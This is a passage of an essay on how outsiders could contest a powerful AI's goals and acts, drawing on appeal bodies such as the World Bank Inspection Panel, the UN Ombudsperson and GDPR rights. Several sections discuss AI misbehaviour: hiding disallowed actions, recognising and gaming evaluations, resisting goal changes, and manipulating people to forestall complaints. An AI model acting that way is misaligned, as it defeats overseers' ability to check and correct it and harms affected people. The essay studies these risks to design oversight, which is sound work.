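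Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and some AI systems have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

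*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such tool, built by training two language models together. The first turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. A better reconstruction suggests the words carry more of the information, although the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

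That result should worry the fisher's panel. The panel could check the AI's stated reason by presenting it with a similar bay where the coalition's boats fish and seeing whether it closes that one too. But an AI that recognised the test could give the fair answer and then decide real cases as before.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that they misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Even if this is right, understanding the neurons would not by itself tell us what the whole system is trying to achieve.

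Looking inside the process of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might also be dangerous. Arbital warns that the futures an AI simulates while extrapolating people's wishes could contain things that would "hack" the mind of anyone who examined them.

The panel may not need a complete account to judge the closure of one bay, but it does need to know whether the AI would have left the bay open if the fish had been plentiful. Judging the AI's goals as a whole would require knowing much more. If the AI were far more capable than the systems researchers now study, nobody could promise the fisher an answer even to the question about the bay.

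### Before the goals, before the act, after the harm

A challenge can change the most before the builders finalize the AI's goals. At that point the fisher has no idea what the AI will do to her beach, and Arbital treats this ignorance as an advantage. Two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on a method for finding it, and more easily before they see the result. Likewise, members of the coalition might accept an objection to the procedure more readily while nobody knows whom it will favour. The fisher could challenge who is in the base, how the AI combines wishes, and whether anyone can revise these choices later.

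Forst wants to build contestation into lawmaking instead of leaving it until afterwards, and Pettit replies that he "can only enthuse". The fisher may only be able to challenge the AI's goals early, because once the AI is running it may resist changes, or its builders may have made its goals permanent on purpose. Arbital suggests that people set up checks and balances now to make sure later builders keep to an agreed plan, and outsiders could hold one of those checks.

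If people can challenge each act before it happens, the fisher knows what the AI plans to do to her, but the number of cases becomes a problem. If one outsider in a thousand appealed each year, there would be two million appeals. At one case per panel every working day, or about 250 a year, the coalition would need 8,000 panels. A rich coalition could afford that, but it could not have a panel examine everything the AI did. If the AI chose which plans were serious enough to announce in advance, it would be choosing which of its decisions people could challenge in time. A published list of plans it must announce would be safer. The list might include ending someone's livelihood, moving people from their homes, altering their minds or bodies, and anything irreversible.

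The evidence is best after the harm, because nobody has to predict what will happen. If the AI has only closed the fishing ground, the tribunal can reopen it and the fisher has lost a season, but no ruling will bring the fish back if the AI has dredged the bay and they no longer breed there. The tribunal can then only compensate her, by ordering the coalition to pay her or find her another bay. The threat of paying may make the AI more careful, but a rich coalition can treat the payments as a cost of getting what it wants.

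The fisher therefore needs the AI to wait for the panel's ruling before it does anything irreversible. But waiting can harm other people. Suppose her appeal has a one-in-five chance of success, she would lose 100 if the bay were gone for good, and everyone else would lose 10 from a three-month delay. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 10 = 8, since the delay is a waste only if her appeal fails. So the AI should wait. If it could undo the work later and she would lose only 5 in the meantime, the expected loss from going ahead would be just 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the work could start.

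This sum is sensible between neighbours but unreliable when one person is weighed against six billion. If the delay set back each member of the coalition by a millionth of a unit, their total loss would be 6,000 units, and the AI would never wait for her. A rule that protected her would have to limit how much other people's convenience could count against a serious and permanent loss. It would also need an exception for emergencies such as an approaching storm, when waiting may do irreversible harm.

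### An AI that knows who will complain

A superintelligent AI could probably predict most complaints and might respect them in advance. For instance, it might foresee that the fisher would object to a port and build it further along the coast. This inhibitory control would be better for her than winning an appeal, since she would need no lawyer and lose no fishing days.

But the AI could use the same prediction to keep its plan and prevent the complaint. It could tell her discouraging but true things about her chances. It could settle privately with the few people who were sure to win, so that no ruling would help anyone else. Over a generation, it could draw the village's children towards work in the city until nobody minded losing the beach. Republicans count misrepresentation as interference, but it is harder to say when selecting which truths to tell people becomes control.

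Pettit says that public opinion restrains a government if people know the standards it should meet, notice when it falls short and object forcefully, and if independent media compete to inform them. He quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish thinker Adam Ferguson, who praised the people's "refractory and turbulent zeal". An AI that made everyone calm and contented could remove that zeal even if every tribunal stayed open.

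If the builders rewarded the AI for causing few complaints, it would prevent them in whichever way was easier, and changing a person's mind may often be easier than moving a port. Forbidding it to consider complaints at all would remove its reason to manipulate the fisher, but also its reason to accommodate her.

A more promising design would ensure that the AI gains nothing from an affected person's silence. An independent panel could pick some of the AI's actions at random, whether or not anybody had complained, and ask whether the people affected had grounds to object. The AI could then improve its record by giving people fewer grounds to object, but not by discouraging complaints. The panel would have to consider what people wanted before the AI began to influence them, because otherwise an AI that successfully manipulated them would pass. Evidence of those earlier wishes would become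 less useful over time, since people also change their minds for reasons of their own.

### People who cannot complain

Random checks would also protect some people who can never bring an appeal. Forst says that nobody needs a "justification driver's licence" to have a right to reasons. We should treat people who cannot yet reason, or no longer can, in ways we could justify to them "given our best accounts of their justifiable interests and needs". Somebody has to supply that account, and a proxy could do so by bringing challenges on these people's behalf.

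An infant's proxy may one day have to answer to the adult the infant becomes, which gives the proxy a reason to take care. Uncontacted peoples can speak for themselves, but asking them would require contact, which could bring disease and end their way of life. Their proxy should mostly insist that the AI leave them alone.

Future people are in the worst position, because the AI's choices help determine who will be born and what they will care about. People born after the port opens may never miss the beach. Their proxy would do better to argue from what almost anyone would need, such as good health and the ability to change the arrangements they inherit, than simply to predict what they will say. A proxy for animals can present evidence of their distress, but Forst's argument is about human beings, so this proxy would need a different starting point, such as the claim that suffering is bad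 whoever suffers it.

Pettit recalls John Locke's image of government as a trustee that acts for the people. A trustee manages property for someone else, who can go to court if the trustee abuses the position. If that person is a small child, an adult must bring the case as a proxy. Without the adult, no one could enforce the trustee's duties, but the adult also decides what the child's complaint is. Proxies whom the coalition appointed and paid might complain very little. It would be safer to have several independent proxies, any of whom could bring a case, because the AI would then have to win over all of them. The fisher should be free to refuse a proxy, since she can speak for herself.

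### What an effective right would need

An appeal that gave outsiders real editorial power over the AI would have to meet at least these conditions:

- Anyone the AI could seriously affect can challenge its goals as well as its actions, and independent proxies can do so for those who are unable to.
- The tribunal asks whether the person could reasonably reject the plan, and does not treat the coalition's shared values as the answer.
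- Outsiders have as much say as the coalition in choosing the judges, and neither the coalition nor the AI can remove a judge for an unwelcome ruling.
- The AI announces serious plans in advance with its reasons, and the tribunal has some reliable way to check that those reasons are the real ones.
- Outsiders can bring challenges before the builders fix the AI's goals, and the AI afterwards waits for a ruling before it does anything irreversible, except in an emergency.
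- The tribunal can order a change to the goal behind a plan, so that the AI does not pursue the same goal by other means.
- Independent reviewers examine some actions that nobody has challenged, and look for signs that the AI has discouraged complaints.

With present methods, nobody could meet the condition about checking the AI's reasons when the system is this capable. The coalition would also have to hear challenges to the AI's goals before switching it on, when the fisher might not yet know about the project.

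## What happened where outsiders could appeal but not decide

For more than thirty years, people with no vote in certain international institutions have been able to complain about what those institutions do to them. A farmer displaced by a World Bank dam and a man on a United Nations sanctions list, for example, can each take their case to a body set up to hear such complaints. Pettit was optimistic about this kind of contestation, but the results so far are mixed.

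### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams. According to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), the Bank created the Inspection Panel in 1993 under pressure from communities its projects had harmed, above all the Narmada Bachao Andolan, an Indian movement against dams on the Narmada river. In Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, legal academics who helped establish the Panel, call it the first independent body of its type at any international organisation.

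People can complain if they believe that a Bank-funded project has harmed them or is likely to. They must also allege that the harm came from the Bank's failure to follow its own policies, for example on consultation, environmental assessment or resettlement. They have no case if the Bank followed its policies, even if the project harmed them.

The Inspection Panel's three members decide whether a complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate. The Bank's board accepts or rejects the recommendation. In April 2026, the Panel reported that the board had agreed to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest project in Indonesia. If an investigation finds failures, the Bank's managers write an action plan for the board to approve. The Panel cannot order the Bank to pay anyone, and it cannot stop a project, which a Roman tribune might have been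 able to do.

By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, or about six a year. In the 2025 fiscal year it handled eight new requests and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*. That year it also recommended, for the first time, verifying whether managers had carried out an action plan, in a case about a coastal protection project in Togo.

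A separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), hears complaints about the Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC). Since 2020 the Bank has also offered mediation for complaints about public projects. Bradlow and Hunter count a Ugandan road case, which involved risks to women and children, as a success. They count a case about an Indian coal-fired power plant as a failure, since the CAO's finding against the IFC had no effect.

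The best-known Indian coal case began in 2011, when fishing communities near the Tata Mundra plant in Gujarat complained to the CAO, the IFC's complaints body. The CAO found in 2013 that the IFC had not properly considered the plant's effects on the communities. The IFC disputed much of the finding, and the plant kept running. The communities then sued in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that the IFC did not have absolute immunity from lawsuits, but lower courts later dismissed the case on other grounds, and the communities got no remedy from either the complaint or the lawsuit.

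Even complaints that lead to action take years. A task force that the Bank's boards appointed to study the complaint bodies reviewed nine cases (World Bank Group Task Force, *Draft Report for Public Consultation*, 2026). All nine had passed the first stage between 2015 and 2023, but only three had closed by March 2026. In the other six, the actions that the parties had agreed to or the board had approved were still being carried out or monitored. The task force chose these cases for the lessons they offered, so they may not be typical.

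The Asian, African and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development have similar bodies. These bodies sometimes work together. When people complained about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, the World Bank's mediators handled the complaints in a single process with the CAO and the African Development Bank's complaint body. It was the only such case for the World Bank's bodies since 2021.

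Campaigners disagree about how well the World Bank's accountability system works. In Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, the group's policy director reads the task force as finding the mechanisms "generally working well". Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* criticizes the Bank's "persistent inability to deliver remedy". Both could be right, because a body can investigate complaints fairly and competently without securing a remedy, such as the return of land.

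### Getting off a sanctions list

The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida or ISIL (the Islamic State group). Every country must freeze their assets and stop them from travelling. A listing requires no criminal charge or conviction, and at first people on the list could not appeal to any independent body.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the Security Council's sanctions list in 2001. The European Union froze his assets, and he sued in its courts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither told him the evidence against him nor given him a fair chance to answer it. The court could strike down the European law that put the Security Council's decision into effect, though it had no power over the Council itself. The ruling threatened the sanctions system,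 since sanctions work poorly if a large economy stops applying them.

The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson the following year. The timing suggests that the judgment helped, although some governments had also been pressing for a fairer procedure. Kadi petitioned the new office and came off the list in 2012. The EU had meanwhile frozen his assets again, and its courts ruled for him twice more, in 2010 and 2013.

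Anyone on this list can now petition the Ombudsperson, whom the UN Secretary-General appoints. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and considers whether there is enough reason today to keep the name on the list. The Ombudsperson does not review the original decision, so a petitioner can be removed from the list without learning whether he should ever have been on it.

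The Ombudsperson then makes a recommendation to a committee on which all fifteen members of the Security Council sit. The committee's guidelines, published by the UN Security Council (2023), give that recommendation unusual force:

- If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays, although any member may propose removing it.
- If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, members have ten working days to object. If nobody does, the name comes off.
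- If somebody objects, the name still comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members oppose removal or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council.
- If a member refers the case, the sanctions continue until the Security Council decides.

Whether disagreement helps or hurts the petitioner depends on the default. In the committee, he stays on the list only if every government opposes removing him, so one friendly or indifferent government can prevent this. But a single government can also refer the case to the Council, and the sanctions then continue while the Council argues. That government must act openly before its fellow members. Up to the spring of 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

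By 28 March 2025, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had gone through the whole process, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee granted 72 of these (69 per cent) and refused 33. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The committee removed another person in June 2025, according to a UN notice reprinted in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

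This is a much better result than most complainants get from a development bank, but the process is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's petition reached the committee in June 2023, and his name came off the sanctions list in August 2024. Lionel Dumont waited almost as long, and the sanctions on both men remained in force throughout.

The office itself is fragile. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) welcomes a new rule that lets petitioners see a redacted copy of the full report on their case, but complains that the office still lacks full autonomy. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval. In one case the UN at first had no money for him to travel to interview a petitioner, and the committee had to extend his deadline by two months. Richard Malanjum, who had held the post since 2022, resigned in March 2025, effective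 that October.

The Ombudsperson's mandate also expires unless the Security Council renews it. *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (United Nations, 2024) reports the latest extension, of 36 months from June 2024. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. They must apply to a Focal Point, whose role the Council strengthened in 2024 but to which the 60-day rule does not apply.

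Disputes between governments can also disrupt the process. The chairs of sanctions committees manage removal requests, but Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the Council could not agree on whom to appoint as chairs in 2026. The main cause was a quarrel over sanctions on Iran. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026), and each month's Council president was acting as caretaker. The deadlock could have delayed requests from petitioners with no connection to Iran.

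### Environmental complaints across borders

The Espoo Convention, a European treaty of 1991, covers projects likely to cause serious environmental damage in another country. The state planning the project must notify the other country and let the public there comment on the same terms as its own public. It must take the comments into account, but it may still go ahead. Danes living opposite a planned Swedish nuclear power station, for example, would have a right to be heard but no veto.

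The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in certain decisions and go to court. States may not deny people these rights because of their citizenship or where they live. Any member of the public can complain to an independent Compliance Committee that a state has broken the convention, without having to show personal harm. The committee reports its findings to a meeting of the member states, which can issue a warning or suspend some of the state's privileges under the treaty but cannot cancel a permit.

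The British government decided that Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, was unlikely to cause significant damage abroad, and it did not notify other countries. Complainants in Germany objected that a severe accident could affect them. The Espoo committee found in 2016 that Britain should have notified countries that might be affected. The Aarhus committee found in 2017 that Britain had not given the German public a reasonable chance to learn about the decision and take part in it.

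Britain later consulted other countries, but construction continued. The complainants had established that Britain owed them a hearing, though by then a hearing could hardly change whether Britain built the plant. The findings may have helped people elsewhere more, since other governments could learn from them that a small chance of a very large accident can be enough to require notification.

### People the court would not hear

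The European Court of Human Rights can do more than any of these committees. Its judgments bind states, and it can tell a state to suspend an action while a case is pending if someone faces imminent and irreparable harm. But it hears complaints only from people within the jurisdiction of the state they are complaining about.

In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people from Portugal argued that 33 European states were violating their rights by failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They lived only in Portugal, but said the other 32 states had enough control over their lives, through emissions, to bring the applicants under their jurisdiction.

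The court declared the whole case inadmissible. It accepted that emissions in one country harm people in others, but held that this did not put the applicants within the jurisdiction of the other 32 states. Accepting their argument would have let almost anyone in the world bring a climate case against any of the states. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first used the Portuguese courts.

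On the same day, the court ruled for an association of older Swiss women in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, finding that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. The two cases concerned the same kind of harm, but the Swiss women were complaining about their own government.

The court's position resembles the all-subjected principle, because it protects people under a state's power but not those whom the state merely affects. The court recognises some exceptions, for example when a state controls territory abroad. A court that followed the same approach might therefore hear the fisher outside the coalition if the AI occupied her beach, but probably not if the AI ruined her catch by warming the sea from a thousand kilometres away.

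### What a success rate leaves out

The Ombudsperson's 69 per cent success rate covers only people who complained, and the share of people needing protection who receive it may be much lower. If 1,000 people had equally good grounds for complaint, but only 20 complained and 15 of them won, the success rate would be 75 per cent, although only 1.5 per cent of those with good grounds would have been helped.

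Many people seem never to complain. The Ombudsperson received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024 and suspected that many people on the list did not know about the office. Others may be afraid to complain. The Inspection Panel's annual report (2023) discusses how often complainants ask for confidentiality and worry about intimidation.

The people who do complain are not a random sample either. People with strong cases have more reason to petition, which raises the success rate. The committee granted 70 of the first 100 petitions it decided through the full process, then two of the next five. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and even a real fall would not show that the procedure had become less fair, because later petitioners may have weaker cases.

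Success rates also leave out some of the good that a complaint body does. The 72 successes exclude four people whom the committee removed from the list before the Ombudsperson's process had finished, perhaps because a petition made governments reconsider. No total includes people whom a government decided not to list because it expected to have to defend the listing, or dams that a bank redesigned for fear of a complaint. In Pettit's terms, the figures record interventional control but not inhibitory control, which may be larger.

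Measuring that part would require a comparison with what the institution would have done otherwise. The World Bank's history may allow one, since the Panel covered public projects from the early 1990s but the private-sector arm had no equivalent until 1999. A researcher could check whether resettlement or environmental assessment improved sooner in the public projects. The result would need careful interpretation, because the two kinds of project differ and the Bank was changing its policies in the same years. The researcher would also need a measure of harm that did not come from complaints, since a new complaint body can make an institution look worse by revealing old problems.

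A change in conduct does not always help the people at risk. A bank that fears complaints might treat villagers better, or it might stop lending in places where villagers know how to complain. Either response would reduce complaints. The task force's interviews and close reading of selected cases can show how a complaint proceeded and whether the parties thought the process fair, but they cannot distinguish between these two responses.

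### What seems to make a difference

| Body | Who can complain | Who has the last word | Does the challenged act stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | People whom a World Bank project has harmed or may harm | The Bank's board | No |
| UN Ombudsperson | People and organisations on one sanctions list | The sanctions committee or the Security Council, but removal is the default if the Ombudsperson recommends it | No |
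| Aarhus Compliance Committee | Any member of the public | A meeting of the member states | No |
| European Court of Human Rights | People within the jurisdiction of the state concerned | The court | Sometimes, to prevent irreparable harm |

The bodies with the strongest remedies admit the fewest outsiders. Anyone may complain to the Aarhus committee, but it cannot stop a project. The European court can bind a government, but it turned away six people affected by that government's emissions. States may accept this combination because neither body threatens them much, since the committee can only advise and few people can ask the court for a judgment.

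The force of the remedy appears to matter most. The Ombudsperson has less institutional independence than many courts, but the Ombudsperson's recommendations take effect unless governments block them. The Panel's findings lead only to a plan that the Bank's own managers write. However, the Panel might achieve less even if its findings took effect under the same rule, because restoring a displaced village may cost millions, whereas taking a name off a list costs a government almost nothing.

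Kadi's case suggests that an outside court can strengthen a weak right of appeal. Before 2008 the Security Council had little reason to give people on the list a hearing. It acted after judges it had not appointed showed they could obstruct its sanctions. The fishers in Gujarat had no such support once the American courts had dismissed their case, and the IFC could dispute the finding against it with little risk.

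None of the first three bodies stops the challenged act while it considers a complaint. For someone on a sanctions list, this means another year without access to his money, which is serious but mostly reversible. The delay is worse for people living on the site of a planned reservoir, because their land may be flooded before the report is finished. The World Bank lets people complain before the harm occurs, but that helps only if somebody acts on the complaint in time.

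Help for complainants probably matters too. Petitioners had lawyers in 64 of the Ombudsperson's 112 cases, but the published totals do not show whether these petitioners won more often than those without lawyers. The Ombudsperson has tried to recruit unpaid lawyers, saying they help petitioners present clear and consistent reasons. For villagers who fear reprisals, keeping their names secret may help more than legal advice.

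The independence of an investigating body is easiest to judge when the institution it investigates decides to change it. On 9 June 2026 the World Bank Group's board approved merging the Inspection Panel, the mediation service and the CAO under one director general. Bradlow and Hunter had recommended keeping a three-member panel for investigations, with staggered six-year terms, because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. The board published the task force's final report only after voting, and has not yet settled the rules for the new body.

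More than 50 campaign groups have asked to help choose the director general, as the CAO's policy already required for the choice of its own head. Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), a statement by critics of the merger, objects that people harmed by projects were never at the centre of the process. Complainants could join a webinar, but the board of the institution they had complained about made the decision.

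## Rights to contest AI decisions and AI companies' rules today

Suppose a bank's software refuses the foreign tenant a loan, and no employee looks at her application. She had no part in designing the software and cannot vote for the people who regulate it. But if she lives in the European Union, a law that has applied since 2018 gives her the right to contest the refusal. Most of the other rights people now hold over AI also let them challenge a single decision. People outside AI companies have much less power over the rules those companies write for their models.

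### Decisions about one person

The tenant's right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that the article restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still make them if, for example, the person consents or a contract requires it. It must then let the person state their view, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The right does not depend on citizenship, so the tenant has the same right as her neighbours.

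This right gives her some editorial power, but it is weak because the bank reviews its own decision and the law does not specify how. If the bank confirms the refusal, she can still complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 22 leaves a gap when an employee makes the final decision based on the software's advice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

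The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two rights. Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator. A person can also demand an explanation of an AI system's part in a decision that seriously affects her, even if a human made the decision. The second right covers only systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in lending, hiring and schooling.

Both rights were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Since the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

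To use these rights, people also need to know that a decision has been made. Under the United States Constitution, every person has a right to due process, which usually includes a chance to contest what the government does to them. But Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that American states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain those decisions properly or tell people how to appeal.

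### What an explanation lets a person contest

The bank might tell the tenant that it would have lent her the money if she earned €5,000 more. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a model's answer would change if some facts about her were different. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, and they can help her plan her next application. It is less clear that they help her show that the bank was wrong.

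Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to warrant a review, even if it does not prove a mistake. They then ask which errors a counterfactual explanation would expose.

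An explanation of what would have changed a decision can expose discrimination. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant named Kenji, who would have succeeded with one more year of experience, and would also have succeeded if he were white. Only the fact about race gives him grounds for a challenge, so the company has an incentive to tell him about the experience instead. Checking thoroughly for discrimination is also laborious, because it means testing combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. For example, a model that rejects a black woman might also reject white women and black men but accept white men. If each suspect characteristic can change in only one way, there are 3 combinations to test for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

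An explanation can also show that a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation helps him argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he knows a lot about nutrition and his illness.

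Counterfactual explanations are much worse at revealing wrong data. If a bank has recorded Aisha's debts incorrectly, she will find out only if the explanation happens to mention her debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be far simpler.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A case worker might have suggested asking how the test affected the result. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Case workers also cost money, which removes much of the appeal of a cheap explanation.

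Their definition deliberately leaves out whether an organisation should use the model at all. They treat that as a separate question of justification, which experts must largely settle by testing and auditing the model as a whole. This division is sensible, but it leaves individuals unable to pursue some of the most serious complaints. A health system might choose patients for extra care by predicting what they will cost, although costs are a poor guide to needs. A patient whom the system passed over could correct a wrong figure in her file, but her real complaint would be about the designers' decision to predict costs, and an explanation of her own case gives her no way to change that.

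### Getting a post back

Social media companies use software to remove huge numbers of posts, and their users have more experience than most people of appealing automated decisions. Early appeal systems were often poor. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by the researcher Sarah Myers West of 519 users, 230 of whom had appealed. Many of those 230 had trouble finding out how to appeal or never got an answer. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires all but the smallest platforms to hear complaints about removals, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by software alone.

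In 2020, the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began hearing appeals from users whose posts had been removed. The Board's members do not work for Meta, and the company must carry out their ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changing the rule that led to the removal. Meta has to reply in public but may refuse, so a user can get her post restored while the rule stays the same.

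In 2022 people sent Meta's Oversight Board nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published about a dozen full decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. The Board usually overturns Meta's decisions in the cases it hears, but it chooses difficult and important ones, so its record does not show how often Meta is wrong. Its decisions may help many more people if Meta then treats similar posts the same way.

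### Who writes an AI model's rules

The companies that make the leading chatbots publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI (2024) released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 so that people could understand and discuss its choices. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI trains its models to respect the limits set in the Spec. Developers who build products on the models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within what the developers allow.

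OpenAI defends this chain of command by saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the social good, it would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. This is a fair reason to give users a good deal of freedom. But OpenAI still settles some moral questions for everyone when it decides which limits no user can change.

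Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the company's own work. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as the company's vision, and Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped write it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for its views. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI, and trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one of those principles, on disability rights, to its constitution at the time. It has since asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they want from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). OpenAI invites feedback on its Model Spec, and in 2025 it surveyed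 more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some passages in response.

These exercises can improve the documents, and companies can adopt an outsider's suggestion, as happened with the disability principle. But the companies chose whom to survey, what to ask and which answers to adopt. Legislators can force a company to change its rules, and customers can take their money elsewhere, but taking part in a survey gives a person neither power.

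Government consultations have a similar weakness. In 2019, Australia proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published responses and found 65 that discussed appeals or remedies, mostly from universities and businesses. They warn that many voices were missing, especially those of the vulnerable communities that automated decisions tend to affect most.

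### Critics without a veto

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside organisations examine their work from within. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received access to Anthropic much like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

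A critic who can publish may influence a company without being able to block its decisions. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in METR's updated review, and promised another review if any further changes affected its opinion. If a company writes more carefully because it expects such a review, the critic has some of what Pettit calls inhibitory control.

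However, the companies keep considerable control over what readers see. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and explain how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers know that this evidence exists but have to trust METR's account of it.

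OpenAI's evaluators work under time limits as well. Apollo has six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

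These terms do not let an evaluator stop a company from training or releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight.

The evaluators are also asking a different question from the one an outsider might raise. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The answer matters to everyone, because a model that deceives its developers may be dangerous to other people too. But a model could pass every test by carrying out intentions that took no account of the tenant.

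### Changing an answer and changing a goal

The channels differ in what they oblige an organisation to do.

| Channel | Who can use it | What must follow | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to contest | People facing certain fully automated decisions | A human reviews the decision and may confirm it | Editorial |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act | A regulator considers it and can order changes | Editorial, if the regulator acts |
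| AI Act explanation | People whom certain high-risk systems seriously affect | The organisation explains the AI's part in the decision | None by itself, but it helps with a challenge |
| Oversight Board ruling on a post | Users whose appeals the Board selects | Meta carries it out | Editorial |
| Oversight Board advice on a rule | The Board | Meta replies | Consultative |
| Surveys and feedback on a model's rules | People the company asks, or anyone who writes in | Nothing | Consultative |
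| Evaluators' reports | Organisations the company has agreed to admit | The company allows publication, with redactions | Consultative, with the added pressure of publicity |
| Instructions to a model | Developers and users | The model follows them within the company's limits | Authorial, within those limits |
| Writing the constitution or the Spec | The company | Training shapes the model accordingly | Authorial |

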